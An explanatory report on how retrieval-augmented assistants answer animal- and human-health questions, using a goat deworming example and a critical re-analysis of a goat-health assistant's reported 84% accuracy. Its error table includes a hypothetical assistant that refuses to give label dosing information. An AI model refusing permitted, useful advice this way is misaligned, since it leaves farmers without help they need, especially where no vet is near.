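# How Reliable Are Retrieval-Augmented Language Models as Advisers on Animal and Human Health?

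## How a retrieval-augmented health assistant works and what can go wrong

A retrieval-augmented health assistant is a computer program that answers questions about illness and treatment in two steps. It searches a collection of documents, called its knowledge base, for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that it appeals to doctors because developers can add a new guideline or drug label without retraining the model, and readers can check an answer against the passage behind it. The word "assistant" refers to the whole system, which consists of the knowledge base,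 the search, the language model, its instructions and the interface.

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In the UK, 10% of pet owners take pet care advice from AI, though vets remain the main source for 64%, according to the RSPCA's *Kindness Index 2026 key findings* (2026), an annual survey by animal charities. Horse & Hound's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are not a substitute for calling the vet* reported from the same research that the most common reason, at 62%, is to check a sick pet's symptoms. In India, the dairy cooperative Amul launched an assistant in February 2026 that covers cattle health. It is intended for 3.6 million milk producers, according to CDO Magazine's *Meet Sarlaben* (2026). The app that carries it has had over a million downloads, and AI News notes that farmers without a smartphone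 can reach it by voice call.

Professionals also use AI heavily, though often for paperwork. The American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) found that 72% of the US doctors it surveyed used at least one AI application, up from 48% in 2024. *The State of AI in Veterinary Medicine* (Digitail and AAHA, 2026), a survey by a software vendor and an American animal hospital association, found that the share in veterinary practices rose from 39.2% to 83.7% over the same two years. Clinical notes and messages to clients were among the top uses. Simpson (2025), in *Fifth of vets already using AI daily*, reported that vets in a British survey were using AI for administration and also for help with diagnostics, which is closer to advice.

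None of these figures isolates the effect of retrieval, because a general chatbot sometimes searches and sometimes answers from training alone. Purpose-built retrieval assistants exist for both human and animal health. OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. CGIAR's *AI-powered chatbot boosts livestock disease management* describes a chatbot that the International Livestock Research Institute in Nairobi is piloting to answer animal-health questions from published research.

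### One question, from the farmer to the answer

Suppose a farmer in the United States types, "What dose of fenbendazole do I give my goat, and how long do I throw the milk away?" Fenbendazole is a common wormer, given by mouth. The current US label, Merck Animal Health's *SAFE-GUARD® Dewormer for Goats*, gives a dose of 5 mg per kilogram of body weight and requires a 6-day wait before slaughter. It also warns against using the drug in goats that are giving milk, because no one has established how long the farmer must throw the milk away after treatment (the milk discard time).

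A vet may still order a dose that differs from the label. Williamson's *Extending the Efficacy of Anthelmintics* lists an off-label goat dose of 10 mg/kg, with a wait of 16 days for meat and 4 days for milk (figures from about 2013). US rules allow such use only on the order of a vet who has taken responsibility for the animal, and that vet must set a substantially extended waiting period, according to FDA's *The Ins and Outs of Extra-Label Drug Use in Animals*. A livestock library could easily contain both the label dose and the off-label dose, and each would be correct in its own circumstances.

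Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into passages, short pieces of text that the system can search and give to the model individually. Where the developer splits them strongly affects whether the search finds the right text. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about why typhoons strike the Philippines. The search missed the passage with the answer because that passage mentioned only "the country". A drug document can be split in the same way, with "48-hour milk discard time" in one passage and the word "cattle" in the passage before. If passages are very large, a single warning sits among paragraphs on storage and packaging, and the search is less likely to match it to a question.

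Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. It is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the farmer asks a question, the same model converts it too, and the system compares it with the passages by cosine similarity. The system multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This lets the system match "throw the milk away" with a passage about "milk discard time", although the two phrases share only one word. But sentences about cows' milk and goats' milk are also close in meaning, so the system can retrieve a passage about the wrong species.

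Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The usual formula, BM25, weights each word in the question by its rarity and multiplies that weight by a measure of how often the word occurs in the passage. Each repetition adds less than the one before. With the usual settings, in a passage of average length, this measure is 1 for one occurrence, about 1.4 for two, and never more than 2.5. Rarity matters more. In a knowledge base of 1,000 passages where 5 mention fenbendazole and 900 mention goats, "fenbendazole" gets a weight of about 5.2 and "goat" about 0.1. When most passages mention goats, a passage about another animal therefore loses almost no keyword score for leaving the word out.

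Many systems blend the two searches. Han, Liu and Norton (2025), in *Towards an AI-based knowledge assistant for goat farmers based on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, who built their assistant at the Catholic University of Leuven, score each passage D against a question Q as follows:

Score(Q, D) = α · BM25(Q, D) + (1 − α) · cos(Q, D)

The weight α runs from 0 (meaning only) to 1 (keywords only), and they set it at 0.3. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, but BM25 has no fixed ceiling, so an α of 0.3 can give keywords far more than 30% of the influence unless the developer first rescales the keyword scores. The formula as printed has no rescaling step.

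The system then keeps only the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k. Han and colleagues keep three, the Nairobi chatbot keeps five, and Kim and colleagues used sixteen. Invented scores for the goat question, already rescaled to run from 0 to 1, show how much can depend on these two settings.

| Passage | Keyword | Cosine | Blend, α = 0.3 | Blend, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose for cattle and goats, 5 mg/kg | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
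| Off-label goat dose, 10 mg/kg | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Milk discard time for cattle, 48 hours | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Warning: not for goats in milk | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

With α at 0.3 and k at 3, the model receives the cattle figure but not the goat warning. With α at 0.5, the warning comes second and the cattle figure drops out. A larger k would have included all four passages, but it would add more irrelevant text in other cases. Users who tried the Nairobi chatbot in December 2025 disliked its fixed five passages and asked for a relevance threshold instead. Some developers add a second model that re-orders the passages before the final cut, which can move the right passage up or down.

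The language model then receives a prompt containing the farmer's question, the chosen passages, and the developer's instructions. Developers typically instruct the model to use only the passages and to say when the evidence is insufficient. The model generates its answer a word or so at a time. It generates citations by the same process, so a reference at the end of a sentence does not prove that the passage supports the sentence. Readers also cannot always follow up a reference. In the Nairobi trial, for example, some answers cited a source labelled only "document excerpt".

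### The errors, shown on the goat

Five kinds of failure recur in tests of these systems, and the farmer's question can produce all of them.

| Error | What the assistant writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: leaving out something the user needed | "Give 5 mg/kg by mouth and wait 6 days before slaughter." | Both facts are right. The warning about milk is missing. |
| Commission: recommending something inappropriate | "Give 10 mg/kg today." | The dose is genuine, but a farmer may not give it without a vet's order. |
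| Fabrication: stating something false or unsupported as fact | "The label sets a 72-hour milk discard time for goats." | The label has no such figure. |
| Misattribution: applying a true statement to the wrong drug, disease, species or patient | "Discard the milk for 48 hours." | That is the figure for dairy cattle. |
| Refusal: declining to answer | "I cannot advise on medicines. Please see a vet." | The farmer loses the dose and the slaughter wait, which are on the label. |

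Of these, misattribution is probably the hardest for a farmer to catch, because the citation leads to a real document that contains the figure. The source could even be the US Food and Drug Administration's January notice approving the first generic version of the drug (FDA, 2026), which gives the 48 hours for cattle and, in the next sentence, a 6-day withdrawal period for goats. The notice does not mention goats' milk.

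The model may also treat that silence as a negative answer. Leung and colleagues describe a company whose 2018 records contained nothing about fundraising. When asked how much the company had raised that December, the model answered that the company had raised no funds. It should have said that the documents did not settle the matter. A health assistant making the same mistake would say "there is no milk discard time for goats". A farmer would naturally take this to mean that the milk is safe to drink at once, which is close to the opposite of what the label means.

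These categories overlap. "Discard the milk for 48 hours" is a misattribution, but it also leaves out the warning and recommends something inappropriate, so two people marking the same answer may classify it differently. Refusal is sometimes correct. An assistant is right to decline to say how long to discard goats' milk, provided it explains why and still gives the rest of the answer. Terms also vary between studies. Many researchers call fabrication "hallucination", while Han and colleagues use the word for both factual inaccuracies and unsupported information, which are different faults.

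### True, supported and complete

A statement is factual if it is true and faithful if the cited passage supports it, so it can be one without the other. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *VetScore*, a method for checking veterinary answers. They told their expert markers to judge whether the excerpt supported a claim, regardless of whether the claim was correct.

An assistant might write "Do not use this drug in goats that are giving milk" and cite the FDA notice. The statement is factual because it is true, but unfaithful because the notice contains no such warning. A farmer who checked the citation would have good reason to distrust the advice, even though it is correct.

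An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be wrong, and old documents are an obvious cause. Suppose the question had been about a dairy cow. Merck Animal Health's *Safe-Guard® Dewormer for Beef & Dairy Cattle and Goats Suspension 10%* (2021), a printout of a 2015 label that is still on the web, states that dairy cattle have no milk withdrawal period. FDA's *Freedom of Information Summary NADA 132-872* records that the agency re-evaluated the milk discard times for all fenbendazole products. Merck Animal Health's *SAFE-GUARD® Suspension 10% Gallon* page now gives 48 hours for the liquid, and the current figure for the paste is 96 hours. If an assistant found the old label and quoted it exactly, a farmer who followed the answer would send milk to the dairy too early.

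Completeness is the share of the necessary content that an answer contains. Kim and colleagues measure it against a list of "must-have" statements for each question. A list for the goat might have four items: the dose, the waiting period before slaughter, the warning about milk, and the need for a vet's order for anything beyond the label. The reply "5 mg/kg by mouth, 6 days before slaughter", with the FDA notice as its source, is true and faithful but scores two out of four because it omits the milk warning and the need for a vet's order. Checking each sentence against its source cannot detect these omissions.

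Automatic scores can also mislead, depending on how they define what they measure. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a scoring tool that counts an answer as faithful if it does not contradict the retrieved passages. Systems with retrieval scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while the test without passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict.

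### Animal patients and human patients

Drug doses in human medicine vary with the patient, and an ordinary dose can be wrong for a child or someone with failing kidneys. Veterinary doses also vary between species, and no single conversion works for every drug. Goats need 1.5 to 2 times the sheep dose of a wormer, depending on the drug, according to SARE's *Sustainable Control of Parasites in Small Ruminant Production*, a US farming guide. Williamson recommends doubling the sheep dose for every wormer except levamisole, for which the dose is 8 mg/kg in sheep and 12 mg/kg in goats. An assistant that doubled the levamisole dose would recommend 16 mg/kg, which is 33% too much. Williamson warns that an overdose of more than 30% can poison the animal, which may collapse and die within hours.

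Most of the worm drugs listed in Merck Veterinary Manual's *Drugs for the Treatment of GI Parasites in Goats*, including ivermectin and moxidectin, had no US approval for goats as of 2023, so the label is often no help. Waiting times for off-label use are then partly estimates. Langston University's *Medications Commonly Used in Goats and Approximate Withdrawal Times* explains that where goat data are lacking, the US residue databank starts from sheep or cattle figures and adds a safety margin. This borrowing between species is legitimate and done by specialists, but it can look much like the misattribution in the table above, and a marker without veterinary training may struggle to tell them apart.

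The waiting times protect people who eat the meat or drink the milk, and who never saw the advice, from drug residues. Human prescribing seldom carries this risk. Bad advice can also harm others by letting infection spread. Some diseases, such as foot-and-mouth disease in cattle, sheep and goats, are notifiable, meaning that the law requires people who suspect a case to report it to the authorities. In human medicine this duty usually falls on a doctor or laboratory, but a farmer may be the only person who has seen the animal. An assistant that suggests a home remedy for blisters on the feet without mentioning the duty to report puts neighbouring farms at risk.

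Farmers also treat animals in groups, so they may give the wrong dose to two hundred animals in a morning. Advice that suits one goat can also be bad for the herd. Williamson blames decades of deworming whole herds on a fixed schedule for the spread of drug-resistant worms, and recommends treating only the animals that need it.

Lucy Grieve of the British Equine Veterinary Association told Horse & Hound that horses cannot tell us how they feel, so diagnosis often rests on physical examination and tests, which a chatbot cannot perform. It has to rely on the owner's description instead. Doctors face the same difficulty with babies and unconscious adults, but in veterinary medicine it is normal. A vet may also be far away. CGIAR describes herders across Africa who struggle to get timely, credible advice. Telling them to see a vet may be no help, which makes both a needless refusal and a confident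 mistake more harmful than they would be where vets are nearby.

Retrieval-augmented assistants work the same way for animals and people, and can fail in the same ways. They can recommend a children's dose for an adult or a cattle dose for a goat. They can also draw on outdated sources, such as a withdrawn guideline in a hospital's knowledge base or an old drug label on the web. Their answers depend on what a worried person thinks to type. Han and colleagues partly address this for diagnostic questions. If a farmer reports only that a lamb has diarrhoea, their assistant asks how severe it is, how long it has lasted and what other signs there are before it suggests a cause. The farmer with the goat gave neither its weight nor any reason to think it had worms, and a careful vet would have asked about both.

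## Reading an accuracy claim: a goat-health assistant that scored 84 per cent

Han and colleagues report that the Leuven goat assistant answered 84.22% of its test questions correctly. A farmer would probably take this to mean that about five in six of its answers are safe to follow. That depends on who wrote the questions and what the team counted as correct, and the average changes if every question is given equal weight. The study is a good example to work through because the team published enough detail for a reader to check most of this.

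### The assistant and its six versions

The knowledge base consists of 125 articles from Govaerts & Co, a Belgian company. Of these, 68 are about nutrition, 30 about preventing and treating disease, 17 about milk, 9 about rearing and 1 about basic farming. Most are ordinary text, with 56 tables among them. Five are decision trees, diagrams that lead from one sign of illness to the next and then to a likely cause.

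Language models process text in sequence and can match a number in a table to the wrong column. The team therefore used rules to pair each cell with its column heading, and used a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to write each row as a sentence. A row with "hay" under "Feed" and "85" under "Dry matter (%)" might become "Hay contains 85% dry matter".

The team traced every route through the decision trees from the first question to a diagnosis and found 58. One leads from mild diarrhoea, through "1–3 weeks" and variable signs with limping, to rotavirus, coronavirus or the parasite Giardia. The team turned these routes into 180 question-and-answer pairs. In some pairs, the farmer gives every detail and the answer names the likely cause. In others, a detail is missing and the correct answer is a request for it. The assistant's clarifying questions come from this second kind of pair.

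The assistant uses Qwen3-8B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2025, to write its answers. The model runs on a single consumer graphics card and usually replies in under a second. Larger models were already available, so the scores show only what a small model could do that year.

Han and colleagues tested six versions of the assistant. They ran each version three times and averaged the results.

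| Version | What it had | Validation average | Test average | Test questions right, out of 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model alone | 9.35% | 10.93% | 7 |
| 2 | Search of the article text | 77.44% | 69.67% | 67 |
| 3 | Version 2 plus tables as text | 78.04% | 73.15% | 67 |
| 4 | Version 2 plus decision-tree pairs | 86.61% | 72.40% | 68.5 |
| 5 | Version 2 plus tables and trees | 87.73% | 77.47% | 71.7 |
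| 6 | Version 5 plus web search | 87.90% | 84.22% | 75.3 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, converts the published score for each category back into a number of questions. Some of these numbers are fractions because the scores are averages of three runs. The printed test average for version 5 seems to be a mistake, since its five category scores average 76.85%. Version 6 searches the web through Google when the articles match a question poorly, or when the user asks for the latest information.

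### Where the questions came from

All 1,324 questions in the validation set come from the material that the assistant searches. For 1,076 of them, the team split the articles at their subheadings and had a language model write questions and answers about each part. Another 68 came from the tables, and the remaining 180 are the decision-tree pairs.

Each validation question came from the articles, so its answer is in them. The question also probably shares many words with its source passage, which makes the passage easier to find. Farmers use their own words and ask about things that no article covers. The 87.90% on validation therefore measures how well the assistant can find and repeat what is in the articles.

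The decision-tree pairs are a more serious problem. The team put these 180 pairs into versions 4, 5 and 6 and then used the same pairs to score those versions, so the assistant had the answers before the test, a flaw known as leakage. Accuracy on these questions rose from almost nothing to 87.03%. The paper describes the pairs as fine-tuning data in one place and says elsewhere that the method leaves the model's weights unchanged, but there is leakage in either case.

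The leak matters most for disease, because 153 of the 393 validation questions on disease are decision-tree pairs. Between versions 2 and 4, the validation score for disease rose from 53.68% to 84.99%. On the 15 disease questions that experts wrote separately, the score rose only from 80.00% to 83.33%, a gain of half a question. A test this small cannot rule out a real benefit from the trees, and perhaps few of the 15 questions needed them. But the large gain on validation is not evidence that the assistant diagnoses new cases better.

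Some of the reference answers also look wrong. In the examples that Han and colleagues print, "My lamb has diarrhea for two weeks" appears twice with different reference answers. One asks only about the pattern of signs, while the other also asks about severity. (The examples say "lamb", perhaps because the Dutch word also covers young goats.) In another example, the missing detail is the animal's "age at onset", but the reference answer asks how long the illness has lasted, so an assistant that made the same mistake would get full marks. For a ten-day-old animal that fell ill this morning, the age at onset is ten days, but the illness has lasted less than a day.

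The 86 test questions are better evidence, because specialists in goat health wrote them by hand. The paper calls this set independent, but its acknowledgements thank Wim, Lander and Willem Govaerts for the questions and Govaerts & Co for the articles. Lander Govaerts also coordinates the company's part in Farmtopia, the EU project behind the study, according to Farming News' *The EU Project Farmtopia Aims To Improve Feed And Animal Health Managment*. This isn't improper, and the paper is open about it, but people who know a set of articles well tend to ask questions that the articles cover, in the same terms.

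Ten of the 86 questions were outside the knowledge base. These are the closest the study comes to testing what happens when a farmer asks about something the developers did not foresee. Versions 2 to 5 got five of them right, and version 6, with web search, got six, so the improvement from 50% to 60% comes from a single question.

### Redoing the average

The published scores for version 6 break down as follows.

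| Category | Validation questions | Validation score | Test questions | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 393 | 84.68% | 15 | 91.19% |
| Nutrition | 708 | 91.85% | 43 | 89.92% |
| Rearing | 64 | 89.21% | 13 | 100% |
| Goat milk | 149 | 93.75% | 10 | 60% |
| Basic farming | 10 | 80% | 5 | 80% |
| Average of the five categories | | 87.90% | | 84.22% |
| Average weighted by question | 1,324 | 89.7% | 86 | 87.6% |

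The 84.22% is an unweighted average of the five test scores, so the 5 questions on basic farming count for as much as the 43 on nutrition. Weighting each score by its number of questions (86 in total) would have given the team a slightly higher figure, about 87.6%.

The unweighted average counts each topic equally, while the weighted average counts topics in proportion to their number of test questions. Both are legitimate, but neither reflects how often farmers ask about each topic, which the study did not measure. Half of the test questions are about nutrition, so the disease score is a better guide to how the assistant handles sick goats, though that score is based on only 15 questions.

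An unweighted average can also make small changes look large. One basic-farming question moves the average by 4 percentage points, while one nutrition question moves it by less than half a point. Of the roughly 7 points that web search appears to add to the test average, 6 come from two questions, one on milk and one on basic farming.

Adding tables raised the unweighted average across subjects from 69.67% to 73.15%, but the number of correct answers stayed at 67. The assistant gained one correct answer each in disease, rearing and milk, and lost three in nutrition. The tables should have helped most in nutrition, because 51 of the 56 are about that subject.

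A score from 86 questions also depends partly on luck, because a different 86 would have produced a different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this effect could be. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh questions of the same kind and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the assistant's true rate. The Wilson interval, which suits small tests, is:

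(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.876 and n = 86, the interval runs from about 79% to 93%.

The more familiar textbook formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), can fail badly on small tests, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows. For example, the assistant got all 13 rearing questions right, so p is 1, the square root is zero, and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. That would mean 13 correct answers were enough to prove that the assistant never gets a rearing question wrong. The Wilson interval is 77% to 100%.

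For the 15 disease questions, the range is about 67% to 98%. That few questions are barely enough to distinguish an assistant that gets one disease question in three wrong from one that gets one in fifty wrong. For milk, where the assistant got 6 out of 10, the range is 31% to 83%.

Running the test three times does not help much with this, because all 258 answers are to the same 86 questions. The repeats measure how much the assistant varies when it answers the same question again, but not how well it would do on other questions. The interval also covers only the chance involved in which questions were chosen. It does not allow for questions that suit the library, or for a marking method that passes wrong answers.

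### What the team counted as correct

A computer, rather than a vet or farmer, marked each test answer. It compared the answer with a reference answer using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are, and counted it as correct if the score was at least 0.85.

BERTScore relies on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on one of its successors. The model splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. The program then finds the best match in the other text for every token, using the same cosine similarity as the assistant's search. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, define three quantities, where a stands for the assistant's answer, r for the reference answer, and |a| and |r| for their numbers of tokens:

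P = (1/|a|) · the sum, over every token in a, of its best similarity to any token in r

R = (1/|r|) · the sum, over every token in r, of its best similarity to any token in a

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) falls when the answer contains material with no counterpart in the reference, and recall (R) falls when the answer leaves out something in the reference. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low. The Leuven paper prints the F1 formula without the 2. This must be a misprint, because with that formula no answer could score above 0.5 and every answer would fail.

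Suppose the reference answer is "You must not use this drug in goats that are giving milk", and the assistant leaves out "not", so its answer has 11 words to the reference's 12. If, for illustration, the 11 shared words each match at 0.98 (slightly below 1 because their surroundings have changed) and the closest match for "not" is 0.60, then precision is 0.98, recall is (11 × 0.98 + 0.60) / 12 = 0.95, and F1 is 0.96. A farmer who followed this answer would do the opposite of what the label requires, yet the answer passes easily. Even if "not" matched nothing, F1 would be 0.94. In a longer answer, leaving out one word would lower the score by even less.

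Han and colleagues write that BERTScore gives more weight to words that carry more meaning. This weighting is optional in the original method, and the Leuven formulas leave it out. Including it would not have solved the problem, because it favours words that are rare in the reference answers, and "not" is common.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) confirms this weakness with real BERTScores. Language models wrote conclusions from summaries of medical studies, then did it again with the factual claims in every summary reversed. Qwen3 8B, the model in the goat assistant, averaged a BERTScore of 0.840 with the true summaries and 0.845 with the reversed ones. When a panel of three stronger language models marked the conclusions against a detailed rubric, Qwen3 8B's average fell from 2.72 to 1.03 out of 5.

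Similarity scores can also miss large differences between numbers. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a score of 0.97 between two sentences about a company's revenue, one reporting a 2% increase and the other a 20% increase. They also found that "4%" scored as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". The program splits "3.56" into several pieces but keeps "4" and "40" as one piece each, and the model treats those two as similar. Their examples come from finance, but the same mechanism would apply if a dose of 5 mg/kg became 50 mg/kg.

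BERTScore does respond to numbers a little. When Huang and colleagues randomly changed a number in a sentence, 92% of the time the version with the closest number scored higher than the one with the furthest. But the differences in score are small, and a pass mark of 0.85 discards them.

Harmless rewording can lower a medical text's score as much as a dangerous error does. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) altered reports on spine scans and measured the change in BERTScore. Reversing a finding lowered the score by 6.6%, the same as a harmless paraphrase. Naming the wrong part of the spine lowered it by 5.3%. Adding standard headings and making other structural changes that kept the medical content the same lowered it by 11.5%.

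Researchers knew of this weakness before the Leuven team chose the measure. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reported that BERTScore did not penalise changed numbers and dates. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) described earlier experiments in which sentences and their negations scored as highly similar. *ReEvalMed* (2025) later found that the measure tolerates harmless variation in medical reports but penalises clinically significant errors too little.

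BERTScore was not designed to judge whether a piece of advice is right. Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on machine translation and image captions, where it agreed well with people's judgements of which system was better. Ranking systems over many texts is easier than judging a single answer. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* compared several automatic measures with physicians' marks, using a rank correlation where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. BERTScore reached 0.41, while GPT-4, by now an old model, reached 0.76 when it marked the same answers against reference answers.

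The pass mark is hard to interpret because, as Zhang and colleagues found, scores occupy only a narrow part of the possible range. The software's notes on PyPI, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, describe the range as "exceedingly small" with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Zhang and colleagues therefore offered a rescaled score, which subtracts b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and divides by 1 − b. If random pairs averaged 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25.

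In the spine study, one model averaged almost 0.90 even though its report on a back scan began by describing clear lungs. On that scale, nearly everything would meet a pass mark of 0.85. In the Leuven study, more than 90% of the answers from version 1 scored below 0.85, so the scale there was probably different. But the Leuven paper does not name the exact model used to compute the scores or state whether the team rescaled them, so readers cannot tell how strict the pass mark was.

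Han and colleagues sensibly checked 200 sample answers by hand before choosing 0.85, but they do not report how many of the 200 were misclassified at that threshold, or whether any came from the test set.

Wording may also explain part of the gap between version 1 and version 2. On its own, the language model got only 7 of the 86 questions right, and none of the 13 on rearing. It may have known very little about goats, but it may also have given reasonable answers that were worded differently from the reference answers. If so, the retrieved passages would have brought its wording closer to the reference answers. This could help explain why version 2 was marked right on half of the ten outside questions, although no article covered them. Someone would have to read the answers to find out how much of the gap comes from wording.

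The decision-tree answers are especially easy to match because many follow a template, such as "Please tell me" or "Please describe" followed by the missing detail. An assistant that asked for the wrong detail would still share most of its words with the reference. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* withdrew one of its own conclusions partly for this reason. It says its high BERTScore more likely came from shared template wording than from good reports.

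### The sixteen errors

Han and colleagues then sorted the 16 errors that recurred over the three test runs of version 5 by type. Eight were omissions and three were hallucinations (false or unsupported content). Two were "unsupported reasoning", meaning plausible answers that missed the core of the question because the assistant lacked context. The other three were correct answers whose wording put them just below 0.85.

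The paper concludes that omission is the main problem and accounts for about half of all errors. This estimate is loose because it rests on only 16 cases, 8 of them omissions, which gives a 95% interval of 28% to 72%. Three of the 16 were correct answers, and it makes more sense to leave them out. Omissions are then 8 of 13 real errors, or 62%, with an interval of 36% to 82%. Omission was the most common type of error in this sample, but the sample is too small to show whether it makes up a third of the assistant's errors or four-fifths.

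The method of selection may also have favoured omissions, because the team inspected only answers that BERTScore had failed. An answer that leaves out several points has low recall and is likely to fail, whereas one with the wrong dose or a missing "not" is likely to pass and go uninspected. Misattributions, such as a cattle figure in an answer about goats, could therefore be common even if none appeared among the sixteen. An answer that omits only a one-line warning could also pass, so the true number of omissions may be higher too.

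For the same reason, the three correct answers are weak evidence that the published score is too low. Counting them as right would add about 3.5 percentage points to version 5's weighted score. But if only three of version 5's roughly 72 passing answers were wrong, the gain would disappear. The team does not report checking the passing answers.

The error analysis is also inconsistent. All three hallucinations were about goat milk, and the paper attributes them to poor material from web search, but the errors came from version 5, which had no web search. A mistake in the version number doesn't convincingly explain this. Version 6 gave about 32 wrong answers over its three runs, so 16 of its questions could have failed repeatedly only if each failed exactly twice and no other question failed. The cause of the hallucinations therefore remains unknown, and filtering web results might not prevent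 them.

The count of 16 is also hard to interpret because the paper does not define "repeated". Version 5 got about 14 questions wrong in an average run, so 16 questions cannot have failed in all three runs, though they could have failed in at least two. The conclusion also puts the other error types at under 20% combined, but the paper's own figures for them add up to 50%. These slips do not change the main scores, but they are a reason to treat the breakdown as a rough guide. The breakdown also does not record how much harm each error could have done, so leaving out a feeding tip would count the same as leaving out a warning about drug residues.

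### What the study establishes

The clearest result is that giving the model the articles raised the number of test answers that passed from 7 to 67 out of 86. The 95% intervals, 4% to 16% and 68% to 85%, are so far apart that luck with the questions cannot explain the difference, though some of it may be due to wording. The model's answers became much more like the ones that experts wanted.

The study also supports converting tables and diagrams into text, at least to make their contents retrievable. On the 68 validation questions about tables, accuracy rose from 58.62% to 88.79% after the conversion. Those questions came from the same tables, so the result shows only that the information reached the model, but a developer needs to know that first. The low score on milk, which the team attributes to topics that the articles do not cover, also suggests where to add material.

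The 84.22% is the average, over five topics, of the share of answers whose text was similar enough to a reference answer. The study does not establish how often a farmer would receive wrong or dangerous advice. Han and colleagues posted the paper on 11 September 2025, and there appears to be no later or journal version. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot mark the answers again. The team still could, since two or three vets could read all 86 answers in full, including those that passed the similarity test.

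## Choosing the questions and marking the answers

Before testing the goat assistant, the team had to choose the questions, settle how many to ask, and decide what would count as correct. The assistant's score of 84.22% depended on those decisions, and anyone testing another assistant faces the same ones. The source of the questions comes first, because it limits how people can mark the answers.

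### Where the questions come from

Exam questions take the least work, because examiners have already written them and agreed on the answers, and a computer can reliably mark thousands of multiple-choice answers. However, *PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that a model can pick the right option from superficial patterns in the choices, so its score may overstate its clinical reasoning. A farmer's question also comes without options. If an exam asked about fenbendazole in goats' milk and offered "24 hours", "48 hours", "96 hours" and "nobody has established a figure", the last option would suggest an answer that the assistant might not have produced alone. The earlier veterinary benchmarks that Kim, Ham and colleagues found were all multiple choice.

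A language model can also write questions from the assistant's own documents. Each question then comes with the passage that answers it, so a developer can check whether the search finds that passage. *SheepDoctor* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used prompts to build 5,987 question-and-answer samples on 207 sheep diseases. Questions like these help a team build a system but, like the goat assistant's validation questions, they are weak evidence of how it will handle farmers' own questions.

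Experts know which mistakes are dangerous and can write questions likely to produce them, such as one about a drug with different doses for sheep and goats. In *When Pigs Get Sick*, Mairittha, Sawanglok and colleagues (2025) had AI write 3,986 validation questions for a pig-disease assistant and had vets compile a test set of 812. Both sets came from reference documents, so even the vets' questions covered only what those documents contain. Only 32 of the 812 test questions ask for a diagnosis. Another 319 ask for facts, and the remaining 461 only require the assistant to sort a message into the right type, such as a request for facts or a description of symptoms.

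*AgroLLM* (Ravindran, Skarga-Bandurova and colleagues, 2026) uses 504 questions to test a farming assistant that searches 19 textbooks. The questions range from life sciences to forestry and business, but no category covers animal disease, so the result has little bearing on advice about sick livestock.

Real users' questions, with their spelling mistakes, missing body weights and wrong guesses, come closest to what an assistant will face. PetQA (September 2026) began with 83,509 posts from Naver Knowledge iN, a South Korean question-and-answer site where 23 verified vets reply to pet owners. Kim, Ham and colleagues kept posts about dogs and cats in which the owner had marked a vet's answer as helpful, leaving 18,827 question-and-answer pairs. The test set has 4,000 of these, half with a picture. In human medicine, Yan, Ji and colleagues built *LiveMedBench* (2026) from 2,756 cases in four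 online communities where verified doctors answer in English or Chinese.

Real questions need cleaning, and this changes what the test can detect. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, corrected the spelling in the PetQA questions and rewrote them in a formal style, so the models being tested never saw the owners' wording. One author checked 100 cleaned pairs and found that 8 had lost essential information. GPT-4o mini also removed answers that only told the owner to visit a clinic. The remaining answers are more informative, but a clinic visit may have been the right advice for some of those owners. Without such cases, the test is less able to catch an assistant that wrongly tells people to wait. The owners' choice of answers also matters, because an owner may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one.

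For most purposes, the best test combines unedited questions from the intended users with expert-written questions about rare dangers that users seldom ask about.

| Test | Source of questions | Size | Marking | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PetQA | Pet owners' posts | 2,000 text, 2,000 with pictures | Comparison with a vet's answer; model judges | 0.571 out of 1 for agreement with the vet (text) |
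| Pig-disease assistant | Vets, from reference documents | 812, including 32 diagnoses | Correct disease among the top two; other answers scored 0 to 5 | 90.63% of diagnoses |
| AgroLLM | Farming textbooks | 504 | Comparison with retrieved passages; manual check | 95.2% |
| SheepDoctor | Prompts to a language model | 5,987 in the whole data set | Similarity of wording and meaning | Higher than GPT-4o |
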